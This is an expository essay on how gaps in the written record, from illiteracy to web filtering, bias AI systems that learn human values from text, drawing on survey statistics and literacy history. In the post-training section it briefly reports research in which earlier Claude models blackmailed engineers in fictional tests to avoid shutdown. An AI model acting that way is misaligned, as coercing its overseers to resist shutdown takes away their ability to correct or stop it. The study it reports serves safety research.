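# Selection biases in the written record as evidence about human values for AI

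## Why writing is used as evidence of human values

Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn about human values comes from the written record, meaning all surviving text, from manuscripts to web pages. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that books, films and the web hold an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it. He said a machine could learn from them "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

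Both of Russell's examples are unusual. Most people never win a medal or go to jail, and writers cover the ones who do for that reason. Russell also said that a household robot would need "a pretty good cross-section of human values", or it might put the cat in the oven when the fridge was empty and the children were hungry. Few people have ever had reason to write down that a family should not eat its cat. A machine that learns from text therefore has to infer everyone's ordinary values from a record that favours unusual events and that only some people wrote.

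### How machines get from text to values

Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and penalties and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. If a robot's owner gets up, makes coffee and then cheers up, the robot should infer that the owner values coffee in the morning.

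Text can give such a machine its starting point. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell described a Bayesian version of the method. The machine begins with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for what a person might want, and updates it as it observes behaviour:

P(R | b) ∝ P(b | R) × P(R)

Here R is one candidate set of rewards, b is the behaviour, and P(R) is the prior. Someone pressing buttons at a cash machine probably wants money. If the same person steps back and repeats the routine in front of a camera, the better explanation is that they are acting in a film. Russell suggested that novels and other books could give a machine a general prior about human preferences, which it would then refine for each individual, for example after learning that its user is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

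The formula also shows where a skewed library would do damage. If the machine observes one user for long enough, the evidence from that user's behaviour can outweigh a bad prior. But for people whose behaviour it never observes, it has only the prior, and many of them probably left little writing.

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to have machines learn directly from stories. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Riedl argued that nobody can write a complete manual of social behaviour, but that a culture's stories can demonstrate it, because what characters do, especially protagonists, shows what the culture finds appropriate. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes the pair's system, Quixote. An earlier program, Scheherazade, gathered story plots from many people online and combined them into a plot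 graph, a map of the normal sequence of events. Quixote turned the graph into a signal that rewarded a learning agent for acting as the protagonist would. An agent told to fetch a prescription as fast as possible would otherwise discover that robbing the pharmacy is quickest, but Quixote's rewards lead it to wait in line and pay.

Riedl saw a problem with learning from stories that people write of their own accord. A news report of a bank robbery describes what set it apart from other bank robberies, so a program that read only the news would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Riedl called any story interesting enough to tell an "outlier". Readers can sometimes infer the normal course of events from a surprise, and children's books do describe ordinary things such as a visit to the doctor. His other remedy was to ask crowd workers for typical stories. Quixote, an early demonstration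 of learning values from stories, relied on these and so mostly avoided the written record.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) trained models on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. The team chose a children's comic because authors who write for adults often assume that readers already know the norms. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence comes with a label. The team took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, trained several models on half of them and tested the models on the rest. The best model matched the comic's label 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for twenty human participants. A model that outperforms people at this task has learned the magazine's judgments, which may differ from those of its readers.

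The same model was right on 74.1% of plot events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, with no further training. Before the test, the researchers removed plot events that they judged overtly racist or misogynistic, which cut the set from 1,462 to 900. They then dropped every event on which more than one of five American raters dissented, which left 555. These steps are reasonable in building a test, but they also removed the events where the norms of the 1920s differed most visibly from those of 2019, and the events that people in 2019 disagreed about. Frazier and colleagues acknowledged that the comic represents specifically American norms.

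Today's large language models begin their training with pretraining, in which they learn to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, explain why a model picks up values by learning to predict text. One of their examples is a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Anthropic takes this effect into account in its plans. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training.

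In post-training, the next stage, developers use examples, feedback or rewards to shape the base model's behaviour, usually to turn it into an assistant. Much of the feedback passes through a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the standard method, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) summarises, annotators mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers train the reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores to train the original model.

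The judgements of living people only partly replace those in the written record at this stage, because developers typically build reward models out of pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. The Llama group gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human comparisons. Among answers to a request for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The researchers found the same split in the underlying pretrained models, which places its origin in pretraining. This does not identify the text responsible,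 or show that text rather than some other difference between the two families was the cause.

A model does not necessarily hold values in the same proportions as its training text. Marks and colleagues describe a base model as something like an author who can produce many characters, and post-training as the refinement of one of them. If so, a model could represent a minority view well but never express it, or a few documents could have a large effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that pretraining text keeps its influence. In fictional test scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that where safety training had left gaps, the models reverted to expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. When they trained an experimental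 model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The science fiction explanation remains an inference, and the experiment concerns fictional AIs rather than groups of people, but it does show that training on documents alone can substantially change a model's behavior.

Post-training data is also a written record, with its own imbalances. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as supporters of different parties, gave different answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions that the training had covered, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the examples. When the models reasoned before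 answering, their preferences stayed close to the mixture in the data. Developers therefore cannot rely on post-training to reduce a skew, and may well increase it.

### Values, preferences and stated attitudes

Russell spoke of "values" in 2015 and mostly of "preferences" in 2020. Frazier and colleagues treat values as preferences over sequences of actions. The words are interchangeable for most engineering purposes, but the differences between them matter when text is the evidence.

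A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and weighs against other important things. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) notes, in a review of attempts to extract values from large text collections, that psychological theories treat a person's values as a connected system rather than a list of separate items. A preference is narrower, ranking one option above another in particular circumstances. A stated attitude is what someone says or writes for or against something.

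Suppose a widow writes to her brother, "I have sold the cow and kept the piano." The sentence reveals a preference for this piano over this cow at the price she could get. It does not state her attitude toward pianos or toward her decision, and it leaves open the value behind the choice. She may love music, the piano may have been her husband's, or she may hope that lessons will help her daughter marry well. These motives would lead to different choices next time, and a machine with only the letter would have to infer which one applies, using a prior learned from other people's letters.

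### The selection chain

The widow's letter is available as evidence, but most of what people have valued was never written down, and most writing has not been included in a training set. The steps from a person's life to a training set form a selection chain, and the person's values can be lost at any step. One imagined example is a midwife in a provincial town in the 1950s who believes that families should look after their old people at home, however hard that is for them.

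1. **Being able to write.** She never went to school. Her view lasts as long as the people who heard it.
2. **Choosing to write.** She can write, but keeps only a register of births. Everyone she knows agrees with her about the old, so she sees no reason to put it on paper. (Researchers call the gap between how common a thing is and how often people write about it reporting bias.)
3. **Publication.** She sends the local newspaper a letter against the new old people's home. The editor sits on the home's board and leaves it out.
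4. **Preservation.** The newspaper prints the letter. It closes ten years later, and a flood destroys the only complete set.
5. **Digitisation.** A library owns a second set, but scans the national dailies first and runs out of money.
6. **Crawling.** The library scans the newspaper and puts the images behind a search form. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, finds no link to follow.
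7. **Filtering.** The crawler gets the page. A quality filter, the program that decides which crawled pages enter a training set, rejects it for its dialect and its scanning errors.

All seven cases look the same in the training set, because the midwife's view is missing from it each time, but they need different remedies. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, and a grant can pay for more scanning, but it is too late to teach the midwife to write.

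Small differences between groups also compound over the steps in the chain. If one group's views have a 90% chance of surviving each step and another's have an 80% chance, then after seven steps about 48% of the first group's views remain and about 21% of the second's. If both groups started with the same number of views, the first would end up with about 70% of the text and the second with about 30%.

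Whether gaps in the written record matter depends on the target population, the people whose values an estimate is meant to describe. This might be the adults of one country, everyone alive, or everyone who has ever lived, and the same archive can be a fair sample of one and a poor sample of another. Leaving out a midwife does little harm if the people who remain think as she did. Selection bias is the error that arises when getting into the sample depends on what someone wants to measure. The link can be direct, as when an editor suppresses the midwife's letter for its opinion. More often, it is probably indirect, through something associated with opinions, such as schooling, sex, wealth or language. Statisticians have an exact formula for the resulting error.

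### Two different faults

Suppose the midwife's letter gets through all seven steps, but she praises the old people's home in it because the council that runs the home also pays her salary. The sample now includes the person it was missing, but the evidence about her values is wrong.

Missing people and misleading testimony are separate faults in a corpus (a collection of texts for study or training), and correcting one can make the other worse. If a corpus contains too few provincial midwives, a statistician can give more weight to those it has. This helps if the midwives wrote what they believed, but if they wrote what the council wanted to read, it gives more weight to the council's preferences. Riedl's bank robbery example is also a case of misleading testimony, although nobody in it is lying, because even a perfectly representative set of reporters would leave out the routine parts.

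This leaves three questions. How is the written record skewed, and in which direction, both in the people it includes and in the subjects they wrote about? Do systems that learn from text reproduce the skew, reduce it, or amplify it, as the models of Liu and colleagues did? And could a preference learner, meaning any system that infers what people want from evidence such as text, choices or ratings, correct for the skew if it had information about how the evidence reached it? The third question also involves a dispute about whose values should count, because a correction needs a target population and somebody has to choose one.

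## How selection distorts an estimate of what people value

The simplest way to estimate a population's values from text is to count. If 75% of the people who write about a value endorse it, the estimate is that 75% of the population does. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for how wrong such an estimate is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

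The error is the share of people in the record who hold the value, minus the share of the whole population who hold it. The fraction f is the share of the population in the record. The standard deviation of the value, σ, measures how much people differ on it. For a value that people either hold or don't, σ is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the record and holding the value. It is zero if people who hold the value are as likely to be in the record as people who don't.

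For each person, let r be 1 if the record includes them and 0 if not, and let v be 1 if they hold the value and 0 if not.

1. The share of holders in the record is the average of r × v divided by the average of r. The average of r is f.
2. The share of holders in the population is the average of v. Subtracting it gives an error of (average of r × v − average of r × average of v) / f.
3. The part in brackets is the covariance of r and v, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of r is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ.
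4. Dividing by f gives the formula.

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds no matter how people came to write. But it requires v to be right for the people in the record, so it can't be used to detect misleading testimony, such as the midwife's praise for the old people's home.

### A three-to-one example

In a hypothetical population of a million people, half hold some value. Only 1% of the population writes, and people who hold the value are three times as likely to write as those who don't. So 1.5% of holders and 0.5% of the rest write, which makes 7,500 writers who hold the value and 2,500 who don't. The text therefore shows 75% support, 25 points above the true figure. Since √(0.99/0.01) is about 9.95 and σ is 0.5, the correlation ρ between holding the value and writing is 0.25 / (9.95 × 0.5), or about 0.05.

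When so few people write, the correlation ρ cannot get very large. If half the population holds the value and 1% write, its maximum is about 0.1, reached only if every writer holds the value. A correlation of 0.05, tiny by the usual standards, is therefore already halfway to the worst possible case.

Meng converts the damage into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would do equally well. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m. Here σ² is 0.25 and the squared error is 0.0625, so m is 4. The 10,000 writers are worth four people picked at random. (Survey reports often give a different "effective sample size". As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, the usual one allows for the extra variance from unequal weights but ignores any selection bias that remains.)

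Even much weaker selection greatly reduces a sample's effective size. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400. In a tied race, ρ would be this large if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of ρ, and ρ is ten times larger in the writing example, so the effective sample size there is about 4 instead of 400.

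A corpus usually counts documents rather than people, so someone who wrote ten books counts for more than someone who wrote one letter. In the weighted version of Meng's formula, which covers this case, ρ becomes the correlation between holding the value and the amount a person wrote, and 1 − f becomes 1 − f + CV², where CV measures how unevenly the writers share the output. For a given correlation, the error is larger when a few prolific authors dominate the record.

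### Why more text of the same kind does not help

Suppose a bigger crawl raises the share of people in the record from 1% to 10%, and holders are still three times as likely to be in it. The text still shows 75% support. The larger f would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ rises from 0.05 to about 0.17 and cancels the gain, so the record is still only as accurate as a random sample of four people. The figure would be 75% even if every holder and a third of everyone else wrote. Only at that point, with two thirds of the population in the record, would there be no unrecorded holders left, and anyone added would have to be a non-holder.

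Odds make the reason easier to see:

odds in the text = odds in the population × writing ratio

The writing ratio is how many times more likely people who hold a value are to write than people who don't. In the example, the population odds are 1 to 1 and the writing ratio is 3, so the odds in the text are 3 to 1. More text of the same kind makes the estimate of the odds in the text more precise, but it doesn't help separate the population odds from the writing ratio.

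A larger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. An analyst who treated the 10,000 writers as a random sample would report 75%, plus or minus 0.85 points. With 100,000 writers, the margin would fall to 0.27 points, but the estimate would still be wrong.

Population size matters too. Meng shows that the error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample, is ρ × √(N − 1), where N is the number of people in the population. Random sampling limits this error by holding ρ to roughly 1/√N. If the target population is everyone alive, about eight billion people, that is roughly 0.00001. Publishers, librarians and web crawlers are unlikely to keep ρ anywhere near that small by accident.

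Statisticians can check this pattern in elections because they eventually learn the true result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a large survey of the 2024 US presidential election. The survey's estimates for Trump missed by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming. The errors for Kamala Harris followed the same pattern less strongly.

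### Two very large vaccine surveys

The best-known demonstration comes from COVID-19 vaccination, where researchers could check surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures on how many American adults had received a first dose.

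| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Text messages and emails to households | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Online panel recruited through postal addresses | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

A week of the Facebook survey in April 2021 estimated the vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. Household Pulse had lost more than 99% of its effective sample size by May. The official count has errors too, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still have overestimated the rate by 14 to 20 points. The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in ten of eleven waves.

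India had a similar case in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700. But Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized surveys and found that two were also inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 differed significantly, 24 of them by being higher. Averaging surveys does not remove errors that are mostly in the same direction.

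The researchers who ran the Facebook survey objected to this way of judging it. In *Big data, big problems*, a response to an early version of the paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination. But they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, and its effective sample size was much larger for those purposes. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by that summer. Reinhart and Tibshirani also argued that ρ, as calculated from a survey's total error, combines the effects of selection and wrong answers. The published version of the paper acknowledges this.

 

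Meng notes that a dataset can be very good for one purpose and useless for another. Text that is hopeless for estimating how many people hold a value might still correctly rank groups or periods by how common the value is, provided that selection is about equally strong in each. Selection is unlikely to be equally strong in two centuries with very different literacy rates. Bradley and colleagues found that even over five months, two big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

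### Known traits and the value itself

The three-to-one ratio can arise in two ways, and only one of them is easy to correct.

Suppose half the population went to school, and 80% of them hold a certain value, compared with 20% of those who didn't. People with schooling write eleven times as often, but within each group holders and non-holders write equally often. As a result, 75% of the writers hold the value. An analyst who knows each writer's schooling can correct for this by giving each group half the weight, its true share of the population. The average of 80% and 20% is 50%, the true figure. Statisticians call this selection on observables, or say that the data are missing at random, because among people with the same schooling, whether a person wrote is unrelated to whether they hold the value.

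Now suppose that half of each group holds the value, whatever their schooling, and that holders write three times as often as non-holders because theirs is the respectable opinion. Then 75% of the text from each group expresses the value, and any weighted average of the two groups also gives 75%. Here the selection depends on the value itself, but selection on an unrecorded trait, such as piety or wealth, can have the same effect.

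The text alone cannot show which case applies, because both could produce the same corpus. In the first corpus, support was 80% among schooled writers and 20% among the others. If people who held the value were three times as likely to write as those in the same group who did not, the true shares would be about 57% and 8%, and the population share would be about 32% rather than 50%.

The vaccine surveys probably had both problems. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and weighting its answers by education, which it did not do, could have reduced that imbalance. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible reasons, and the survey did not weight for either.

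With opinions, there is more reason to expect that the value itself affects whether people express it. *Silence and Noise* (2026), based on 390 survey responses and 20 interviews, found that social media users who felt less support for their views were less likely to express them, and that those who spoke often adjusted what they said towards the group's norms. Such adjustment is misleading testimony rather than selection, so reweighting the writers would not correct it. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) had to survey members of Reddit communities about which opinions they kept to themselves, since those opinions never appear on Reddit.

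### People with no chance of appearing

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every group in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data. In the schooling example, about one unschooled person in 600 writes, so each of those writers has to represent about 600 unschooled people. This can work, but Meng warns that when the chance of inclusion is small, a slight error in estimating it produces a very large error in the weight.

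Weighting can't correct for a group that never writes, because the record contains none of its members to weight. Suppose the unschooled half of a population never writes, and the writing of the schooled half accurately shows that 80% of them hold some value. The share of the whole population that holds it could then be anything from 40% to 90%, however much the schooled half writes.

The Household Pulse survey could reach only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Axios–Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. In one wave of 995 people, only 21 were in this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

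The assumption that data are missing at random is easier to believe within narrow groups, such as unschooled widows in one province in the 1850s, than within broad ones such as "women". But the narrower the group, the more likely it is that none of its members left any writing, which makes overlap harder to satisfy.

### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach, which is to ask what the data establish if nothing at all is known about the missing people. The population share is a weighted average:

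population share = f × (share among writers) + (1 − f) × (share among non-writers)

In the three-to-one example, the total share of people who hold the value is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × u, where u is the unknown share among non-writers. The total is 0.75% if no non-writers hold the value and 99.75% if all of them do. These worst-case bounds are 99 percentage points apart because 99% of people did not write. Having more writers would not change the bounds if writers were still 1% of the population.

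*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applied this reasoning to a poll from the summer of 2024. The *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 registered voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Leaving out undecided voters, the conventional estimate for Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

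Pollsters know more about voters than that, and modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If Trump's support among non-respondents was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If it was no higher than his support among respondents and at most ten points lower, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. Weighting by age or education does not narrow the bounds unless the pollster also assumes something about the non-respondents in each group.

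The same assumptions have mixed results in the writing example. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of non-writers hold the value gives a population share of about 30% to 70%, which contains the true figure of 50%. Assuming that non-writers differ from writers by at most ten points gives a narrower range, about 65% to 85%, which excludes the true figure. Limiting the ratio between holders' and non-holders' chances of writing may suit text better. If holders were between one and three times as likely to write as non-holders, the true share lies between 50% and 75%. If non-holders could instead have been up to three times as likely to write as holders, the range widens to between 50% and 90%.

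Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief.

### Whether a capable learner could infer the missing people

A language model can do more than count how often a value appears in text. Its training data includes novels about servants, court testimony, complaints about neighbours and histories of who could write. A sufficiently capable model could perhaps use these sources to infer what people who never wrote valued, as a good historian tries to.

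Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that more data of the same type will not solve a missing-data problem, which requires either a different type of data or assumptions about the people who are missing. They also see no sign that current machine learning will beat humans at finding credible assumptions. The first claim is a matter of logic, but the second is a weaker claim because it is a forecast, and a system that has read most of the historical and survey literature might well choose better assumptions than a single researcher.

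A learner that has only the proportions in the text cannot separate how many people hold a value from how often they write. Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the value fit an evenly split population in which holders write three times as often as everyone else. They also fit 75% support if everyone writes equally often, or 25% support if holders write nine times as often. A Bayesian learner would have to choose among these possibilities using its prior, and more text with the same proportions would not correct a bad prior.

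A learner can use richer text to tell these possibilities apart, but only by making assumptions. It could generalise from the few members of a group who did write, if it can identify them as members and they held the same values as those who did not write. It could also rely on what other people wrote about the group, if those observers were accurate and did not choose whom to describe based on those people's values. For example, a landowner's memoir that describes his farmhands as contented is better evidence of the landowner's values than of the farmhands' values.

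The learner could instead carry over a writing ratio from a setting where researchers have measured it. Meng proposed something similar for elections, using the values of ρ from 2016 as a guide to 2020, and the repeated polling errors for Trump in 2024 suggest that such patterns can last. But elections provide a true count every few years, and nobody has ever made such a count for most values.

The written record also contains some evidence of a different type, published surveys. A single page reporting a well-run random survey of 1,000 people would provide far more information than the 10,000 writers in the example, who provide only as much as a random sample of four. A learner that weighted surveys accordingly could correct a great deal of the distortion, at least for the countries and decades that have good surveys.

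A model that can make this correction may not use it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next document, and in the example three out of four writers hold the value. Even a model that had correctly inferred an even split in the population should therefore predict 75% support in the text. The inference would make a difference only if developers asked the model about the population or trained it to answer for the population.

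## Who could write and publish, from literacy history

Illiteracy was the first filter on the written record, and for most of history it excluded nearly everyone. In 1820 only about one in ten people over the age of 15 was literate, fewer than 100 million people, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries ago, only 1 in 10 adults could read*. The share was still barely above 20% in 1900. It was 42% in 1960 and 70% in 1983, according to the World Economic Forum (2022), and it reached 87% in 2022. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 88% for 2024, with 69% in sub-Saharan Africa and 93 literate women for every 100 literate men worldwide. That leaves about 739 million adults without basic literacy, nearly two thirds of them women, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026).

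Suppose that 75% of literate adults in 1820 held some value and, very generously, that all literate adults left a record of their views. With no information about the other 90% of adults, the worst-case bounds from the last section put the share of all adults who held the value anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 66% to 78%. Illiteracy alone can therefore cause only limited error in an estimate about people alive today, although the later steps in the chain can cause much more. For 1820, illiteracy alone leaves the share almost entirely unknown. Literacy statistics show how many people are missing from the record, and often their sex, class and region, but not what they valued.

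### How the estimates are made

Nobody surveyed the world in 1820. Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* combines several kinds of evidence, some of them very indirect.

| Period | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1451–1800 | Book and manuscript production in ten or so European countries | Infers readers from books |
| 1820–1970 | Global estimates that historians reconstructed from surviving records | Early records often accept a signature as proof |
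| 1900–1950 | Official figures from 26 countries | Definitions varied, and minimum ages ran from 5 to 15 |
| About 1950 | Censuses, with UNESCO's own estimates to fill gaps | Rates come in ranges, such as 10–20% |
| 1970 to now | Censuses and household surveys | Often relies on what people say about themselves |

The figures before 1800 come from Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*. They estimated book consumption per person, then inferred the share of people who could read from a demand equation that relates consumption to prices and literacy. The equation assumes that a 1% fall in price raises consumption by 1.4%. The results are fairly close to estimates from signed documents. However, the method infers literacy from the size of the written record, which makes it awkward evidence about whom that record leaves out. It also measures demand for books, not how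 many people wrote them, and most people who buy books never write one.

Modern literacy figures usually rest on a single question, "can you read and write?" In many surveys the head of the household answers for everyone, so the figures are less reliable for women and children, who are less often the head. Other countries infer literacy from schooling. Greece counts people as literate after six years of primary school and Paraguay after two. Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* concludes that the changes over decades are much larger than the margins of error. We can therefore trust the large rise since 1820, but a gap of a few percentage points between two countries may only reflect differences in measurement.

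### What a signature is worth

The word "literate" once meant educated or learned. By the late nineteenth century, as mass schooling spread, it had come to mean able to read and write simple texts. UNESCO now counts people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short sentence about their everyday life. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, however, describes a shift towards treating literacy as several skills, each measured on its own scale. For earlier centuries, historians often have to rely on whether someone could sign their name.

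In the 1970s the historian David Cressy counted signatures on witness statements from English courts. Hailwood's *The Rabble that Cannot Read* summarises the results for the seventeenth century, when about 30% of men and 10% of women could sign their names, a low bar for literacy. Nearly all gentlemen could sign, compared with about 60% of tradesmen and yeomen (wealthier farmers) and only 15–20% of labourers and husbandmen (poorer farmers).

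Hailwood (2023) thinks the division into signatures and marks is too crude, and *The Rabble that Can Write* sorts sign-offs into nine kinds, from full signatures to indistinct scrawls. In 1646, for example, the neighbours of Robert Dowse, of Hackleton in Wiltshire, petitioned the magistrates to let him run an alehouse. Widow Piper marked the petition with a blotted cross, William Hickman with a bold H, and Richard Guy with a backwards R. Cressy's method would count all three as illiterate. *Reading, Writing, and Initialing* (2015) argues that London women who wrote their initials had begun learning to read.

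Signature counts miss many readers, because schools taught reading first and poor families often took their children out at seven or eight, just as writing lessons began. But signature counts can also overstate literacy. Gutiérrez (2023), in *Census-based comparability of data on literacy processes in Western Europe*, compares two French sources for 1872. That year, 71% of brides and grooms signed at their weddings, while the census found that 58.3% of the population could read and write. Part of the gap arises because most people who marry are young, and younger people had more schooling. The rest arises because some people could sign but not write. Overstating literacy is the more serious error for evidence about values, because a person who could sign a register may have been unable to write down their views.

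### Reading, writing and publishing

In Sweden, far more people could read than write. By the end of the eighteenth century practically all Swedes could read in a narrow sense, because families taught their children a fixed set of religious texts that stressed submission to authority. When parish pastors in the diocese of Lund assessed their parishioners between 1813 and the mid-1840s, they recorded only about 10% as able to both read and write (18.7% of men and 1.4% of women). The pastors may have been strict, and the researchers who studied their records put the upper limit at 20%. Even at that limit, four in five parishioners could not write down whether they believed the religious texts they had been taught to read.

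English factory districts had a milder version of the same arrangement. Sunday schools were popular there and taught children to read but not to write, because they considered writing unsuitable for the Sabbath (Henderson 2024, *The expansion of basic education during 'deskilling' technological change*). In France in 1866, 11.5% of people could read but not write, most of them women.

Publishing was a separate barrier, and a higher one for women. In England and Wales in 1872, 74% of brides signed the marriage register, compared with 81% of grooms. But only 10% of the nineteenth-century books in the Library of Congress have authors with female first names, according to *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (Waldfogel, 2023). The comparison is loose because the library is American, but a small difference in the ability to write cannot account for a nine-to-one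 difference in published books.

Women's share of the library's books had reached only 18% by 1960, but it rose to nearly 40% by 2010. By 2020, women were writing most new American books, according to copyright registrations. Those registrations include some unpublished works, whereas the library selects books it considers important. The change of source probably matters less than it might, because sales and reader-review data show a similar rise from the 1960s onwards.

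Waldfogel inferred authors' sex by matching their first names to lists. For books from 1960 to 2016, 71% of the library's records include a first name, and 76% of those could be matched, so the count covers a little over half of the books. The method also classifies authors by their pen names, so Mary Ann Evans, who published as George Eliot, would count as a man.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

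*The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) found the opposite trend in a collection of 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from university libraries. Women wrote about half of the titles in 1850 and only about a quarter in 1950. A smaller sample, taken by hand from the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, also showed the decline.

Waldfogel counted all kinds of books and Underwood and colleagues counted fiction, so women's share could rise in the first count and fall in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that fiction was always a tenth of all books. If women wrote half of the fiction and 6% of everything else in 1850, they wrote about 10% of all books. If a century later they wrote a quarter of the fiction and 17% of everything else, they wrote about 18% of all books. Underwood and colleagues did find strong growth in women's share of books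 other than fiction, interrupted only in the middle of the twentieth century. They consider two explanations plausible for the years up to about 1940: men moved into novel-writing as its status improved, and women gained access to other kinds of intellectual work.

Even among recent books, women's share of authorship varies widely by subject. Women wrote 78% of the romance titles in Waldfogel's Amazon sales data and 11% of those on engineering and transport. In a corpus with equal numbers of books by men and women, most of the love stories could therefore still be by women and most of the writing about machines by men.

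Who writes also affects who gets written about. Underwood and colleagues found that women receive between a quarter and a third of the words that describe characters in novels by men, and close to half in novels by women. This difference hardly changed in two hundred years. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) found that men performed 53.6% of the actions between male and female characters in 87,531 works of fiction, and that male authors were especially likely to make women passive. These results suggest that novels by men are a poor substitute for the ones that women did not write or publish. They do not show that men and women valued different things, because novelists do not simply put their values into their characters.

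### Rulers, schools and languages

People who lived under foreign or colonial rule often had less access to schooling, or had it only in someone else's language. Ireland's Catholics, three quarters of its population, had lost their land and most of their political power under British rule. In the 1871 census, 43% of them could read and write, compared with 69% of Episcopalians, whose church included the ruling minority. In Prussia that year, the overall literacy rate was 86%, but it was 57% in the district of Bromberg, in the partly Polish-speaking east. Prussian statisticians suspected that language explained the gap, but the interior ministry kept questions about language out of the census until 1890.

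Schooling in people's own language could raise literacy quickly. In two mainly Slovene-speaking lands of the Austrian Empire, literacy rose from 34% in 1880 to 82% in 1910 as Slovene schools opened, although part of the rise is due to the later figure leaving out children under 11. Literacy data for most of the colonised world are much weaker. Before 1950, the global series relies on data from only about 30 countries.

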